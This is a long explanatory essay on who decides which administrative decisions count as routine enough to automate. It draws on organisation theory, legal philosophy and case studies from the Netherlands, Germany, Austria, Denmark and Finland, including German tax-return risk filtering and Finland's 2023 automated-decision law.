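# Who decides which decisions are routine enough to automate

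## What it means to call a decision routine

An automated decision is one that affects a person and that an organisation issues without a human examining that person's case. Tax offices, benefit agencies and traffic authorities have issued such decisions for decades. Someone must first choose a case type, meaning a class of cases that the organisation will treat alike, and declare it suitable for automation. Such case types are usually called "routine", but management theorists, economists and lawyers each use a different test for what is routine, and a case that passes one test may fail another.

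Trelleborg was the first Swedish municipality to automate decisions on social assistance claims. *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022) explains that this assistance consists of a national norm and "reasonable" compensation for personal expenses. Applicants must also do what they can to support themselves. Suppose someone claims only the national norm. A programmer calls the claim routine because every step fits into a rule, a lawyer because the statute leaves no choice once the applicant meets the conditions, and a caseworker because the last hundred claims looked the same. If the applicant adds the price of a pair of glasses, the programmer can't write a rule until somebody supplies a price ceiling, and the lawyer wants a person to judge what is "reasonable". The caseworker, who has approved forty pairs this year, still finds the claim routine.

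### Programmed decisions and routine tasks

The caseworker's sense of the word is close to that of Herbert Simon, an American theorist of organisations, who in 1960 separated programmed from nonprogrammed decisions. *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Morton, 1971) reproduces his definitions. A decision is programmed to the extent that it recurs and the organisation has worked out a definite procedure for it, so that nobody has to think it through each time. It is nonprogrammed if the problem is new, if its structure is elusive or complex, or if "it is so important that it deserves a custom-tailored treatment". Simon saw the two as ends of a continuum.

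Under Simon's wording, a decision's importance can be a reason to handle it individually, even when the decision is common and the procedure is clear. For an agency that has stopped people's benefits ten thousand times, that reason would be what the next claimant stands to lose.

Gorry and Morton preferred the words "structured" and "unstructured", and applied them to three phases that Simon had found in all problem solving: noticing that something calls for a decision, working out possible responses, and choosing one. A problem is fully structured only if all three phases follow rules. Their example is a simple warehouse, where stock falls below a set level, a formula gives the size of the new order, and the order goes out. Other problems are easy to solve but hard to notice. This is probably true of many benefit files. The amount is simple to compute once someone sees that an employer reported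 the wrong wage, but a procedure that takes the reported wage as given will never find the mistake.

Economists use a narrower test. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, regardless of how often the task comes up or how much is at stake. They wanted to explain why demand for college-educated workers rose as computers spread. Nonroutine tasks are those that people perform without being able to state the rules. On this point the paper quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell". The distinction fit American data for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, workers spent less of their effort on routine tasks, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. Researchers in the United Kingdom have since tried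 to measure how much government work is routine.

The definition is no longer a reliable guide to what machines cannot do. The paper's examples of nonroutine tasks were driving through city traffic and reading handwriting on personal cheques. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through cities, and software reads handwriting. Engineers did not achieve this by writing down all the rules. *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021) describes a change from rules that humans define in advance to rules that computers extract from past data. Machines can therefore do some tasks that are nonroutine in the economists' sense.

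Two footnotes in the 2003 paper bear on government more than its main argument does. One repeats Simon's observation that control over the environment can substitute for flexibility. A machine that can't improvise can still do a job if people first simplify its surroundings, as an agency does when it replaces a letter from the applicant with a form that accepts only ticks. The other footnote points out that cash machines took over much of the bank teller's work although they could not verify a signature. They didn't have to do everything the teller did, but someone had to accept going without the rest.

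### Bound decisions, discretion and the edge of a rule

Lawyers start with how much freedom the legislature has left the official. In a bound decision, the law fixes the outcome once the facts are clear. An official has discretion when the law allows a choice among several outcomes. An official also has some freedom when a statute sets a condition in vague terms and someone must judge whether the facts meet it. Mitrou and colleagues note that in some European countries a statute must grant discretion expressly, while elsewhere the courts also recognise it where an authority has to assess complicated facts or forecast developments. German law rules out fully automating an administrative decision if the official has either kind of freedom.

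The vague term is the harder problem, and the standard account of it comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes is open to argument. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Deduction cannot settle a case in the penumbra, because logic cannot determine whether a toy car counts as a vehicle, so someone "must take the responsibility of deciding".

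Hart also described a bad way to decide whether something is a vehicle. A judge thinks of a standard vehicle, picks out some of its features (it runs on land, it can carry a person, it propels itself) and treats these as necessary and sufficient in every context. The rule then forbids the electric toy car but not the bicycle. Hart objected that the judge chooses the features but presents the result as logic. A programmer who has to store "vehicle" as a set of database fields has little choice but to rely on a fixed list of features too.

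Cases in the core can be doubtful too. Schauer (2008) recounts the reply of the American legal theorist Lon Fuller, who asked what should happen if a group of patriots wanted to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is doubtful that the rule should keep this one out. The truck may be a worse problem for automation than the roller skates. A careful designer will send objects that look doubtful, such as roller skates, to a person, but the truck meets every criterion for a vehicle, so the system would refuse it without human review.

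The three tests can classify the same permit application differently. Suppose a statute requires an authority to refuse a building permit if a "prevailing public interest" stands against the project, and to grant it otherwise. To the lawyer, this is a bound decision because each answer to the question about public interest leaves only one lawful outcome. To the economist, it is nonroutine because nobody can list in advance everything that would count as a prevailing public interest. If the application is for a carport and the office sees one every week, the decision is highly programmed in Simon's scheme.

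A decision can also be discretionary in law but routine in practice. Dutch officials who awarded student grants once had very wide discretion. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) recall in *Automated Discretion* that an informal office code gave women students a lower grant on the ground that they could sew their own clothes. A programmer could write that rule in one line, which suggests that a rule's merit has little to do with how easy it is to program.

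### From the caseworker to the system designer

Officials sorted people into types long before they had computers. The classic description is by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980), whose *Street-Level Bureaucracy* uses the title phrase for schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and other agencies whose workers deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. These workers' decisions, and the routines and devices they use to cope with pressure, "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A police officer or welfare worker is supposed to respond to the individual, but the caseload is too large, so the worker learns to recognise categories and process people accordingly. Lipsky did not think machines would take this over, at least in teaching, nursing, policing and judging: "We are not prepared as a society to abandon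 decisions about people".

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how some large Dutch agencies handed decisions over to computers, with student grants as one of its cases. Grant officials originally knew most of their students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. But one head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Each automated step needed standard input from the step before, so the earlier steps had to be standardised too. By the early 1980s officials could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 set out the assessment in great detail, and from then on a person looked at an application only if the student lodged a formal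 objection.

Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer in the Netherlands could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the matter, and a judge made the final decision. Then the country moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and built a central information system. A camera recorded the number plate, and software turned the record into a fixed fine, whatever the circumstances. Before the change, a prosecutor might reduce the fine for a driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law did not allow this. This is another example of Simon's tidied environment, because the legislature removed most of the circumstances from the case and the software did not have to weigh them.

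Bovens and Zouridis called the result a system-level bureaucracy. Judgement had moved from caseworkers to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who choose definitions and decide what vague terms mean and how processes connect. The student finance software, for instance, contained a reading of the rules on travel expenses that the administrative court did not accept. A designer's misreading of a rule affects every file the rule applies to, not just the files one caseworker handles.

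The two scholars expected this change mainly where the law has an if/then structure and a centralised agency handles large numbers of similar cases. A statute that only lists interests for an official to weigh is much harder to turn into software. They also thought that software, once running, adds to the pressure for more detailed law and more standard work, which in turn leads to more software. Both of their cases had the conditions that favour automation, and they made no claim about classrooms or hospital wards.

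Later evidence supports them for mass decisions and is mixed elsewhere. Zouridis and colleagues report that in 2014 computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Their chapter also cites 2007 research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that staff in such agencies kept some room for interpretation, which the software hid but did not remove. In social work, Petersen and colleagues argued in 2020 that automation is still a myth, because rules contradict one another and cases are complex. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen judged automation's effect on discretion in Trelleborg to be mainly positive, but they relied on what politicians, managers and caseworkers told them and interviewed no applicants.

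### What the label settles

*What have computers to do with management?*, a short 1959 paper from the American research organisation RAND, predicted that as engineers solved the problems of programming, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economic and other consequences. The Dutch cases suggest that this is right. If it is, calling a type of case routine is a way of exercising power over the people with cases of that type.

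Calling a decision routine determines who gets a hearing. Before 1990, a speeding driver could talk to a police officer at the roadside. Afterwards, the first official to look at the case was the prosecutor, and only if the driver appealed. The collection agency at first left its telephone number off the penalty notice because it did not want the public to contact it.

The savings go first to the agency, which no longer employs hundreds of case managers. Citizens also benefit, because Trelleborg promises a decision on social assistance within a few days and software does not check whether an applicant arrived by car, as a case manager might. But the Dutch agencies fill in tax returns and benefit applications from other bodies' records and expect citizens to spot any errors. Zouridis and colleagues found that the procedure for correcting a record does not always work, and that some systems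 cannot delete a withdrawn decision, so staff can only attach a note that it was inaccurate. Meanwhile, other agencies may have used the wrong income figure in their own decisions.

On paper, ministers and senior managers still approve every new application of the software. By the same account, the discretion left in these agencies is largely the choice of what to automate. Four questions make that choice easier to see in any particular case.

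A legislature, an agency, a court or a supplier may decide which decisions count as routine. An engineer may also do so by finding one category too expensive to program. Civil servants handled some Dutch child benefit claims with a foreign element for roughly that reason.

People use different tests to call a decision routine. A statute may exclude discretion, a manager may count how often a case recurs, and a programmer may ask whether the rule can be written as code. The test can also be a sum of money. Because these tests pick out different cases, it matters which one the decision-maker used and whether anyone stated it openly.

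An exit to a human is the rule or request that moves a case from the automated track to an official or judge. The Dutch student had to object, while the child benefit software set some files aside for suspected fraud or missing data. An exit that requires an objection is of little use to someone who does not know that anything is wrong, and software sets aside only the kinds of cases its designer thought to flag.

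Sometimes a legislature moves the line between routine and other decisions on a known date. The range of automated cases can also change gradually, whether or not anyone formally decided to change it. Dutch grant officials were pressing a button to accept the computer's decisions several years before the Act of 1986 gave the arrangement its legal form.

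## Germany and Denmark: the legislature draws the line

In German general administrative law, only a lawmaker may approve a type of decision for automation, and only where officials have no freedom of judgement. In tax law, parliament approved automation for the whole assessment procedure at once, and software picks out the returns that an official should see. Denmark's parliament acts earlier, by drafting statutes so that fewer decisions call for judgement.

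Germany's federal rules on automation all come from one law, the Tax Procedure Modernisation Act, which came into force on 1 January 2017. The bill originally covered only taxes. The federal parliament added corresponding changes to general administrative law and social law during the debate, according to *Legal requirements and legal limits of fully automated administrative procedures*, a project description from FÖV Speyer, a German research institute for public administration. It had to amend three codes because Germany has separate codes of administrative procedure for tax, social and general administration. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) traces this split to the drafting of the general Administrative Procedure Act, when the finance and social affairs ministries insisted on keeping their own codes. Parliament tries to keep the three consistent, but their tests for automation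 differ.

### What section 35a requires

Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, as worded in Lexmea's *§ 35a VwVfG*, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. An administrative act is a binding ruling by an authority, such as a permit or a fee notice.

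Section 35a requires a legal provision, so it does not authorize automation by itself. A lawmaker has to pass a separate provision for each field, which should ensure that only suitable procedures run without people and that they comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's restriction on decisions made solely by machine. In German usage, "legal provision" covers both statutes and ordinances, which ministries issue under powers that parliament has given them. Vehicle registration, for instance, is based on a section of the Road Traffic Act and a detailed ordinance.

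If a statute says that an authority "may" withdraw a licence after a breach, the authority has discretion to withdraw it, issue a warning or do nothing, so section 35a does not allow the decision to be automated. If the statute says "must", the decision can qualify for automation.

A margin of appreciation concerns whether a statute's condition is met, not the outcome. When a statute uses a vague term, German courts normally decide for themselves whether the authority read it correctly. In a few fields they accept the authority's judgement within limits. The standard example is the marking of state examinations, where courts defer because they cannot recreate the examiner's comparison of one candidate with all the others.

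Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer list four purposes that the parliamentary committee's report gave for the section. The first is to confirm that fully automated administrative acts exist in law. Some scholars had doubted this because nobody forms an intention when software issues a notice, but others pointed out that the same is true when German law treats some permits as granted because the authority missed a deadline. The second purpose is to limit automation and warn against overusing it. The third is to reserve the choice of suitable procedures to the lawmaker, and the fourth is to protect the lawmaker's freedom in making that choice.

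The third purpose has a basis in German constitutional theory, which requires an unbroken chain of legitimacy from the voters to every exercise of state power. An official's decision meets this requirement because the official answers to a minister, who answers to parliament. A fully automated decision is also an exercise of state power, but no official makes it. A parliamentary vote on each type of case is one way to keep the chain intact.

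The Administrative Procedure Act gives way to more specific statutes, however, so Parliament can override its own warning with a later law that allows a machine to take discretionary decisions in a particular field. The section binds the administration more tightly, but the consequences of ignoring it are mild. Scholars tend to regard a decision automated without permission as unlawful but not void, and a court may disregard the breach as an error of form. The authority cannot repair the decision afterwards and has to open new proceedings. If the law required discretion and the machine exercised none, the decision also has a substantive flaw and may be void.

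Lawmakers have used the section sparingly. The main examples are vehicle registration and notices for the broadcasting fee, which the German states' broadcasting treaty has allowed authorities to automate since 2020. The laws on federal travel expenses, electrical equipment and batteries also contain such provisions. Machines were issuing administrative acts long before 2017, because German lawyers class a red traffic light as an administrative act addressed to whoever is approaching it.

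The section covers only decisions with no human involvement. German law does little to restrict software that prepares or recommends decisions, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that authorities already use it in many fields. They also warn that officials may accept its recommendations uncritically and stop exercising the discretion the law gives them. Even without permission to automate, an authority can therefore have an official with full formal discretion confirm what the computer proposes, much as Dutch student grant officials did in the early 1980s.

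### One tax return, from filing to notice

Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code instead lets tax offices assess tax exclusively by automated means if there is "no reason for the individual case to be processed by officials". It has no test of discretion, and the legislature does not have to approve automation for each type of return. Section 31a of the social code uses similar wording for benefits.

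Taxation suits this approach better than most fields. The *Fiscal Code of Germany*, in the Federal Ministry of Finance's official translation, defines taxes as payments that a public body imposes on everyone who meets the law's criteria for liability. Assessing them mostly involves bound decisions, as described earlier, and there are a great many to make. Kube (2021) noted in the lecture slides *Steuer 4.0* that officials often have less than 20 minutes to check an employee's return. A police order, by contrast, can severely restrict one person's freedom and requires an assessment of that person's situation.

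Suppose an employee in Thuringia, a state in eastern Germany, files an income tax return for 2024. About four out of five income tax returns for that year arrived electronically, through the ELSTER system. Risk management software, which section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code permits, then searches the return for anything unusual. If it finds nothing, the computer assesses the tax and issues the notice. Tax officials call this an "Autofall", an automatic case.

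The return can reach an official in three ways. The risk management system may flag it, in which case the official can check only particular points, according to the Thüringer Finanzministerium's *Bilanz der Thüringer Finanzämter 2025*. The tax office may pick it at random. Or the employee may use a special field in the return to describe something a person should consider, such as an unusual arrangement with an employer that fits none of the boxes.

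The tax authorities keep the risk criteria confidential, presumably so that people can't keep their deductions just below the level that triggers a check. But honest taxpayers can't see the criteria either, so they can't know whether an official will look at their case unless they ask for a review by one. Parliament requires a "reason" for human attention, but in practice the people who maintain the software decide what most of those reasons are.

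The free-text field is a better way out of automated processing than the Dutch student had, because taxpayers can use it before the decision and without a legal argument, while the student had to object afterwards. But it helps only people who know what it is for. In December 2025 members of the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg asked the finance ministry whether taxpayers could get a person to intervene. In its answer, in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026), the ministry did not mention the field. It said that tax offices publish general data protection information on their websites, that the law does not require consent, and that taxpayers keep their rights of access and objection.

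General administrative law and social law require an authority that automates a decision to take into account relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic procedure would miss. Unlike tax law, neither code specifies how the person should report them. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think this is defensible because procedures outside tax vary too much for a single reporting method.

Random checks catch individual errors. Of the three exits, they alone can also show what the risk criteria miss, because they include returns that neither the software nor the taxpayer flagged as unusual. This works only if officials examine the selected returns properly, which they did not always do in Bavaria. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), by Bavaria's state audit office (ORH), follows a dispute that began in 2022, when the office reported that the risk management system still had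 flaws more than ten years after its introduction. The auditors wanted much better work on the randomly selected returns and pointed to the special quality teams in North Rhine-Westphalia.

The Bavarian finance ministry refused to copy these teams because there was no evidence from across the states that they improved the work. The auditors replied that such evidence could hardly exist, since only one state had the teams. After a parliamentary committee asked again, the ministry reported in November 2024 that it had covered the subject at a conference and in training courses, but it gave no figures on whether staff now checked the random cases more carefully. By June 2025 the auditors considered their concerns largely met.

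### How many returns no official sees

Baden-Württemberg publishes a single percentage for all income tax cases. Thuringia separates employees from its "general" group of business owners, the self-employed, farmers and landlords. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from the Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025), and the others come from the two documents already described.

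| State | Year | Returns counted | Share with no official involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baden-Württemberg | 2022 | All income tax | 12.6% |
| Baden-Württemberg | 2023 | All income tax | 12.9% |
| Baden-Württemberg | 2024 | All income tax | 15.9% |
| Baden-Württemberg | 2025 | All income tax | 18% |
| Thuringia | 2025 | Employees | about 38% |
| Thuringia | 2025 | General group | about 12% |

The computer handled roughly 28% of returns alone across Thuringia's two groups combined, well above the share in Baden-Württemberg under the same federal law. Both shares are far below the Dutch share of about 90%. The statute therefore explains only part of the outcome. The strictness of each administration's filter must also matter, and so must the mix of taxpayers, since an employee's return is about three times as likely to go through without human handling as a landlord's or a shopkeeper's.

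In Baden-Württemberg, the share of tax returns assessed by computer alone rose by nearly half in three years, and no one had to vote on the change. The total number of cases was also growing. According to the ministry's figures, the computer assessed about 520,000 returns on its own in 2022 and about 750,000 in 2024. A paper of the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg presents the risk management system, and the full or partial automation built on it, as the way tax offices cope with rising case numbers. A growing workload is a good reason to automate, but it doesn't show that the additional 230,000 returns were simpler than those that officials used to check.

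The finance minister of Baden-Württemberg had said in November 2025 that AI processed the 18%, which prompted the questions in parliament. His ministry corrected this, explaining that the risk management system sorted the returns without AI. North Rhine-Westphalia, however, is testing AI for this purpose. IWW's *KI in der Steuerveranlagung* reports that the state has been testing its own tool since May 2025, first in four tax offices and from October in eight. The tool looks for patterns to identify returns that can go straight through without a check. It is meant to speed up notices considerably for employees with simple tax affairs and free officials for complicated cases.

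The wording of section 155(4) can accommodate this tool, since it does not specify how an authority must establish that there is no reason for an official to look at a return. But the tool changes the meaning of "routine". A fixed risk criterion is a rule that somebody wrote and can explain to an auditor, whereas a pattern learned from past returns reflects what officials found when they checked those returns and what they regularly missed. Random checks matter even more with such a tool, because returns it passes without an official seeing them produce no new evidence of its mistakes.

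Other states are trying to do without the tax return. In a pilot project in Hesse, the Kassel tax office sent a proposed assessment for 2024 to people whose tax data it already had in full. About 75% agreed, according to the Hessisches Ministerium der Finanzen's *Präsentation zum OFD-Jahresbericht 2025* (2026). Four more states joined in 2026, and the ministry expected to reach about 500,000 people. Moschinski's *Ämter übernehmen die Steuererklärung* (2026) gives a larger figure, with about one million people nationwide meant to benefit, and reports that some 45,000 people in Schleswig-Holstein have left their return to the tax office.

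This case type covers people about whom the tax office already knows everything relevant, but only the taxpayer can tell whether it does. Someone with a large medical bill that no authority has on record has to notice that the proposal leaves it out. It is encouraging that three quarters agree with the proposal, but people may also agree because the sum looks plausible and they would otherwise have to fill in the tax forms.

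Standardised filing makes further automation easier, as it did in the Dutch agencies. On 1 July 2026 Germany introduced a much easier way to file tax returns by smartphone, starting with single people without children, according to dpa-AFX's *Steuererklärung per 'One Click' geht am 1. Juli an den Start* (2026). The federal finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, now wants to make electronic filing compulsory, according to *Klingbeil plant Pflicht zur elektronischen Steuererklärung* (2026). In Hesse, 86% of income tax returns are already filed electronically, up from about 66% in 2018.

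### Turning discretion into rules

Outside tax and social law, an authority that wants to automate has to deal with the discretion test. One way is to decide in advance how it will use its discretion. Suppose a statute says that a city "may" waive a fee in cases of hardship. The clerks disagree about what counts as hardship, so the head of department issues an internal guideline to waive the fee for anyone on social assistance and charge everyone else. The city must then treat like cases alike and follow its own practice. The statute still grants discretion, but the guideline is a rule that can be programmed.

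Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe such guidelines as a borderline case of permissible automation. A guideline covers typical cases, and German administrative law expects officials to depart from it in atypical ones. A pensioner whose income is slightly above the limit but whose flat has just burned down would have a good claim to a waiver. A clerk might hear about the fire, but software that reads only the income field would charge the fee.

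Section 35a reserves the choice of procedures to the lawmaker, but here the administration removed the obstacle to automation itself by writing the guideline. A lawmaker must still permit the automation and could examine the guideline first. If nobody does, parliament will believe the case type is simple because of a decision that one department made for its own convenience. The Dutch office code that gave women students a lower grant was also a guideline.

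The other way to get around the test applies when the statute grants discretion but the facts leave only one lawful choice, which German lawyers call a reduction of discretion to zero. For example, a building authority may have discretion to order people out of an unsafe house, but it must do so if the roof is about to fall on them. Automation may be lawful in such a case because the authority has nothing left to decide.

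This argument is hard to apply because permission to automate covers a whole type of case in advance, but someone has to examine the facts of each case to find out whether only one choice remains. It works if a fact that a machine can check, such as a missed deadline, reliably rules out every other outcome, but an inspector has to assess the unsafe roof.

Examinations take the same move further. Marking an essay involves a margin of appreciation, but if examiners switch to multiple-choice questions, a machine can mark every paper. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give this as an example of full automation. The examiners use their judgement beforehand, when they write the questions and the list of correct answers. Candidates are treated equally, but they can no longer earn marks for a good argument that the examiners hadn't thought of.

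### The dispute over vague terms

Section 35a mentions discretion and the margin of appreciation, but not vague legal terms as such. This omission affects the building permit that depends on a "prevailing public interest". The decision is bound, so the official has no discretion, and courts fully review the official's reading of the phrase, so there is no margin of appreciation either. As worded, the section would let a machine decide what the public interest requires if a lawmaker had permitted it.

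Some scholars want to close the gap by interpretation. Martini and Nink, whom Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite, argue that such phrases exceed what algorithms can do, even though the decision is technically bound. Guckelberger holds that section 35a applies only to measures that are simple as well as free of discretion. But Ludwigs and Velling point out that nothing in the section's legislative history supports the wider reading. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call this lack of support unfortunate, which suggests that they favor that reading.

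The wording favours Ludwigs and Velling. The argument for the wider reading is also weaker now because it relies on the limits of computers, which have changed since 2017. A language model can now apply the term "prevailing public interest" to a file and produce several pages of reasons. If technical ability were the test, the law would permit more automation each time the software improved.

A stronger reason to be careful with vague terms is that a court cannot trace how a model interprets one such as "the public interest", and the reasons the model writes may not be what produced the result. By contrast, German authorities mostly use deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input and let a court trace each step. Someone also has to take responsibility for the choice, as Hart insisted, and a court's full power of review protects only people who sue. These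 concerns apply even if the model does the task well, but addressing them would require a limit that parliament did not write into section 35a.

The practical stakes are modest as long as lawmakers keep choosing matters like fee notices and number plates for automation, but they would grow if a legislature permitted it for a whole field at once, as the Fiscal Code does. Martini sees the open wording of the tax and social codes as an advantage because it can keep pace with technology. But it also means that the range of automated cases can grow for years without going back to parliament, as the rise in Baden-Württemberg's figures shows.

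### Bavaria and Austria

Seven German states, from Hamburg to Baden-Württemberg, have copied section 35a into their own procedural law. But Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 contains none of the section's restrictions on fully automated procedures. Bavarian authorities can therefore fully automate a decision without a special legal provision or proof that it involves no discretion. Instead, there must be regular checks that the algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective. Authorities must also offer advice, information and hearings by non-digital means, with contact details that are easy to find and always available.

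The Bavarian act lets the agency, rather than the lawmaker, choose which case types to automate, but compensates by requiring the agency to offer a hearing when it uses the automated procedure. This protection is useful because the federal act has, since 1976, allowed authorities to skip the hearing before they issue a decision with the help of automatic equipment. But while a hearing helps individuals who come forward, it does little about a case type that should never have been automated. The regular checks will catch that mistake only if the agency is willing to find fault with its own choice.

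Austria currently has a stricter rule. Its general administrative procedure act requires a human being to approve every decision. Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to a 2026 ministerial draft, state that fully automated systems are incompatible with requiring someone at the authority to make up their mind about each case. Because such systems save a great deal of work, the draft would add a section 18a permitting fully automated written decisions. It would extend this to the act on administrative penalties, so machines could issue some fines as well as permits and benefits.

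The same draft provides for "no-stop" procedures, in which an authority opens and completes a case without an application. Austria already pays family allowance and assesses some employees' tax this way. This is an improvement for people who don't know what they are entitled to. Combined with section 18a, however, it could allow a case to begin and end without an applicant or an official considering it. People who wanted to apply could do so through a chatbot, which could also carry out the authority's legal duty to guide them through the procedure. The authority would have to ensure that the chatbot's advice was correct and keep a record of the conversation.

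### Denmark writes the judgement out of the statute

Section 35a separates statutes that leave officials a choice from those that do not, whereas the Danish approach is to write statutes that leave less choice. In January 2018 all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed on principles for "digital-ready legislation", and since July of that year ministries have had to assess new bills against them. Under these principles, rules should be simple and clear, and authorities should use the same concepts so that they can reuse one another's data. Laws should also allow for wholly or partly digital administration, so drafters should use objective criteria where suitable.

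An objective criterion is a fact that does not depend on who examines the case, such as age, registered address or taxable income. A database query can establish whether a person's income last year was below a stated sum, but an official has to assess whether that person is "unable to support a household". The principles allow professional judgement where a field needs it, but a Danish ministry that drafts a vague rule must expect to be asked why it did not choose one that a computer could apply. In Germany, by contrast, an authority that wants to automate needs a lawmaker's permission.

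Two Danish pensions illustrate the choice, although political aims other than automation also shaped them. When the senior pension began in 2020, an applicant had to show that illness or wear had reduced their capacity to work to at most 15 hours a week in their latest job. Deciding this takes medical evidence and someone to weigh it. The early pension, first paid in 2022, depended on years in the labour market, so officials did not have to judge how worn out anyone was. Someone with 42 years by the age of 61 could retire one year early, and someone with 44 years could retire three years early.

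The early pension was much more predictable than a test of working capacity. A bricklayer could work out years in advance whether they would qualify, and a sceptical caseworker could not refuse them. Two people with the same record got the same answer wherever they lived, and if the authority miscounted, they could prove it. Applicants who take a test of working capacity learn the result only afterwards, and may suspect that another assessor would have decided differently.

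Years of work, however, only approximate what the pension is supposed to recognise. An office worker in perfect health qualified after 44 years, but a bricklayer with a ruined back after 38 years did not. Denmark could accept this because the bricklayer could apply for the senior pension, which required an individual assessment. If the legislature had kept only the pension that a computer can administer, some of the people with the strongest claims would have had no way to pursue them.

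In a 2020 study of Danish social work, Petersen and colleagues argued against the belief that discretion is merely subjective and random. If it were, nothing would be lost by replacing it with fixed criteria. They also found contradictions between rules, which are a further obstacle to automation. A family may need housing, treatment for one parent and help at school for a child, under different statutes whose conditions do not fit together. Removing the caseworker's discretion doesn't resolve the conflict, and leaves the family to sort it out.

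This objection is convincing for child protection and long-term unemployment, but weak for parking permits. Housing support and sickness benefit fall in between, because most files are simple and a minority are not. If the legislature sets objective criteria for all of these files, the simple ones are decided faster, but bad results in the others are harder to correct, because an official who later sees that a result is absurd may have no legal power to change it. The legislature can avoid this by fixing the criteria for granting a benefit and giving officials discretion over people who don't meet them. A computer could then approve the clear cases, and an official would read the rest.

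## Finland and Canada: agencies choose under published rules

In Finland and Canada, the agency that handles the cases also chooses which ones to decide automatically. It must follow general rules and publish its choice. Neither parliament approves case types one at a time, as German lawmakers do outside tax and social law. Finland's rules are in a statute that allows only software following instructions a person wrote in advance. Canada's are in a government directive that allows almost any technique but requires more human involvement as the assessed risk rises.

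### Why Finland needed a law

Finnish authorities automated decisions for years without a general law on the subject. Then taxpayers complained about incorrect tax decisions to the parliamentary ombudsman, who oversees the legality of official action. The deputy ombudsman asked for an explanation in 2018 and found a fully automated process with no appropriate and precise legislation governing it, according to *Regulating Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Hirvonen, 2022). In November 2019 the ombudsman's office announced that the tax administration's procedure did not meet constitutional requirements.

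The Finnish parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution, objected twice to a bill that would have let the Immigration Service automate decisions. It cited the right to good administration and the rule that officials answer for their official acts. That rule is hard to apply to automated decisions. A caseworker who unlawfully refuses a residence permit can be held responsible. But if software refuses the permit because somebody coded a condition wrongly, the caseworker never saw the file, and the programmer may not be an official.

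The GDPR also gave Finland a reason to legislate, because one exception to its restriction on automated decisions is for those authorised by a national law with safeguards. The government's bill of September 2022, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*, was meant to provide that legal basis for the whole administration. The new rules took effect on 1 May 2023 as chapter 8b of the Administrative Procedure Act and chapter 6a of the Information Management Act. Agencies had 18 months to bring their existing automation into line, so the statute largely gave a legal basis to what they were already doing, as the Dutch student finance act had done in 1986.

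### Cases with nothing left to weigh

The adopted text, in Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp*, lets an authority automate a case that requires no case-by-case consideration. The authority may also automate the final step of a case that does require such consideration, if an official has already assessed the parts that need it. In both situations, the software must follow rules that a person drew up beforehand.

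The German test is whether the statute leaves the official a choice. The Finnish test applies to the circumstances of the case, so software can handle one application and an official another, even under the same provision. Suppose two companies want to change their entries in the trade register. One has a new address, and the other has picked a name that customers might confuse with a competitor's. Software could enter the address, but an official would have to compare the names.

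In outline, the patent and registration office, PRH, identifies in advance the factors that allow or prevent automation, and an officer handles any case that does not meet the conditions. It draws its rules from legislation or from established practice in deciding cases. Because practice can supply the rules, a decision can be routine in Simon's sense even if the statute does not spell out the answer.

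The agency itself judges whether a type of case needs individual consideration. The Finnish pension insurer Varma says in *Automated decision-making* that it automates old-age and partial old-age pensions because it has assessed that they do not need such consideration. This is plausible for old-age pensions, which depend mostly on age and recorded earnings. Disability pensions, which depend on medical evidence, are not on its list. But Varma has an interest in automating many types of case, and no outside body has to agree before it starts.

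When an automated system rejects a person's request, that person can demand a free review of every point, and under the general rule a human must decide it. If no such review exists for a decision about an individual, the agency may not automate refusals of that kind. The review is not required when the system grants the whole request and the decision concerns nobody else. If two people want the same thing, approving one request may mean refusing the other, so the second person keeps the right to a review.

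Finnish agencies must also state in every automated decision that a machine made it and where to find the agency's published decision to automate. The Dutch student received no comparable notice. But the agencies don't have to name a person who can answer questions, as they do in other decisions.

### Why the rules must come from a person

The statute defines processing rules as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance to steer automated processing. This definition keeps machine learning out of fully automated decisions. *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025) contrasts this with the German approach, under which a system may learn from data as long as the decision involves no discretion.

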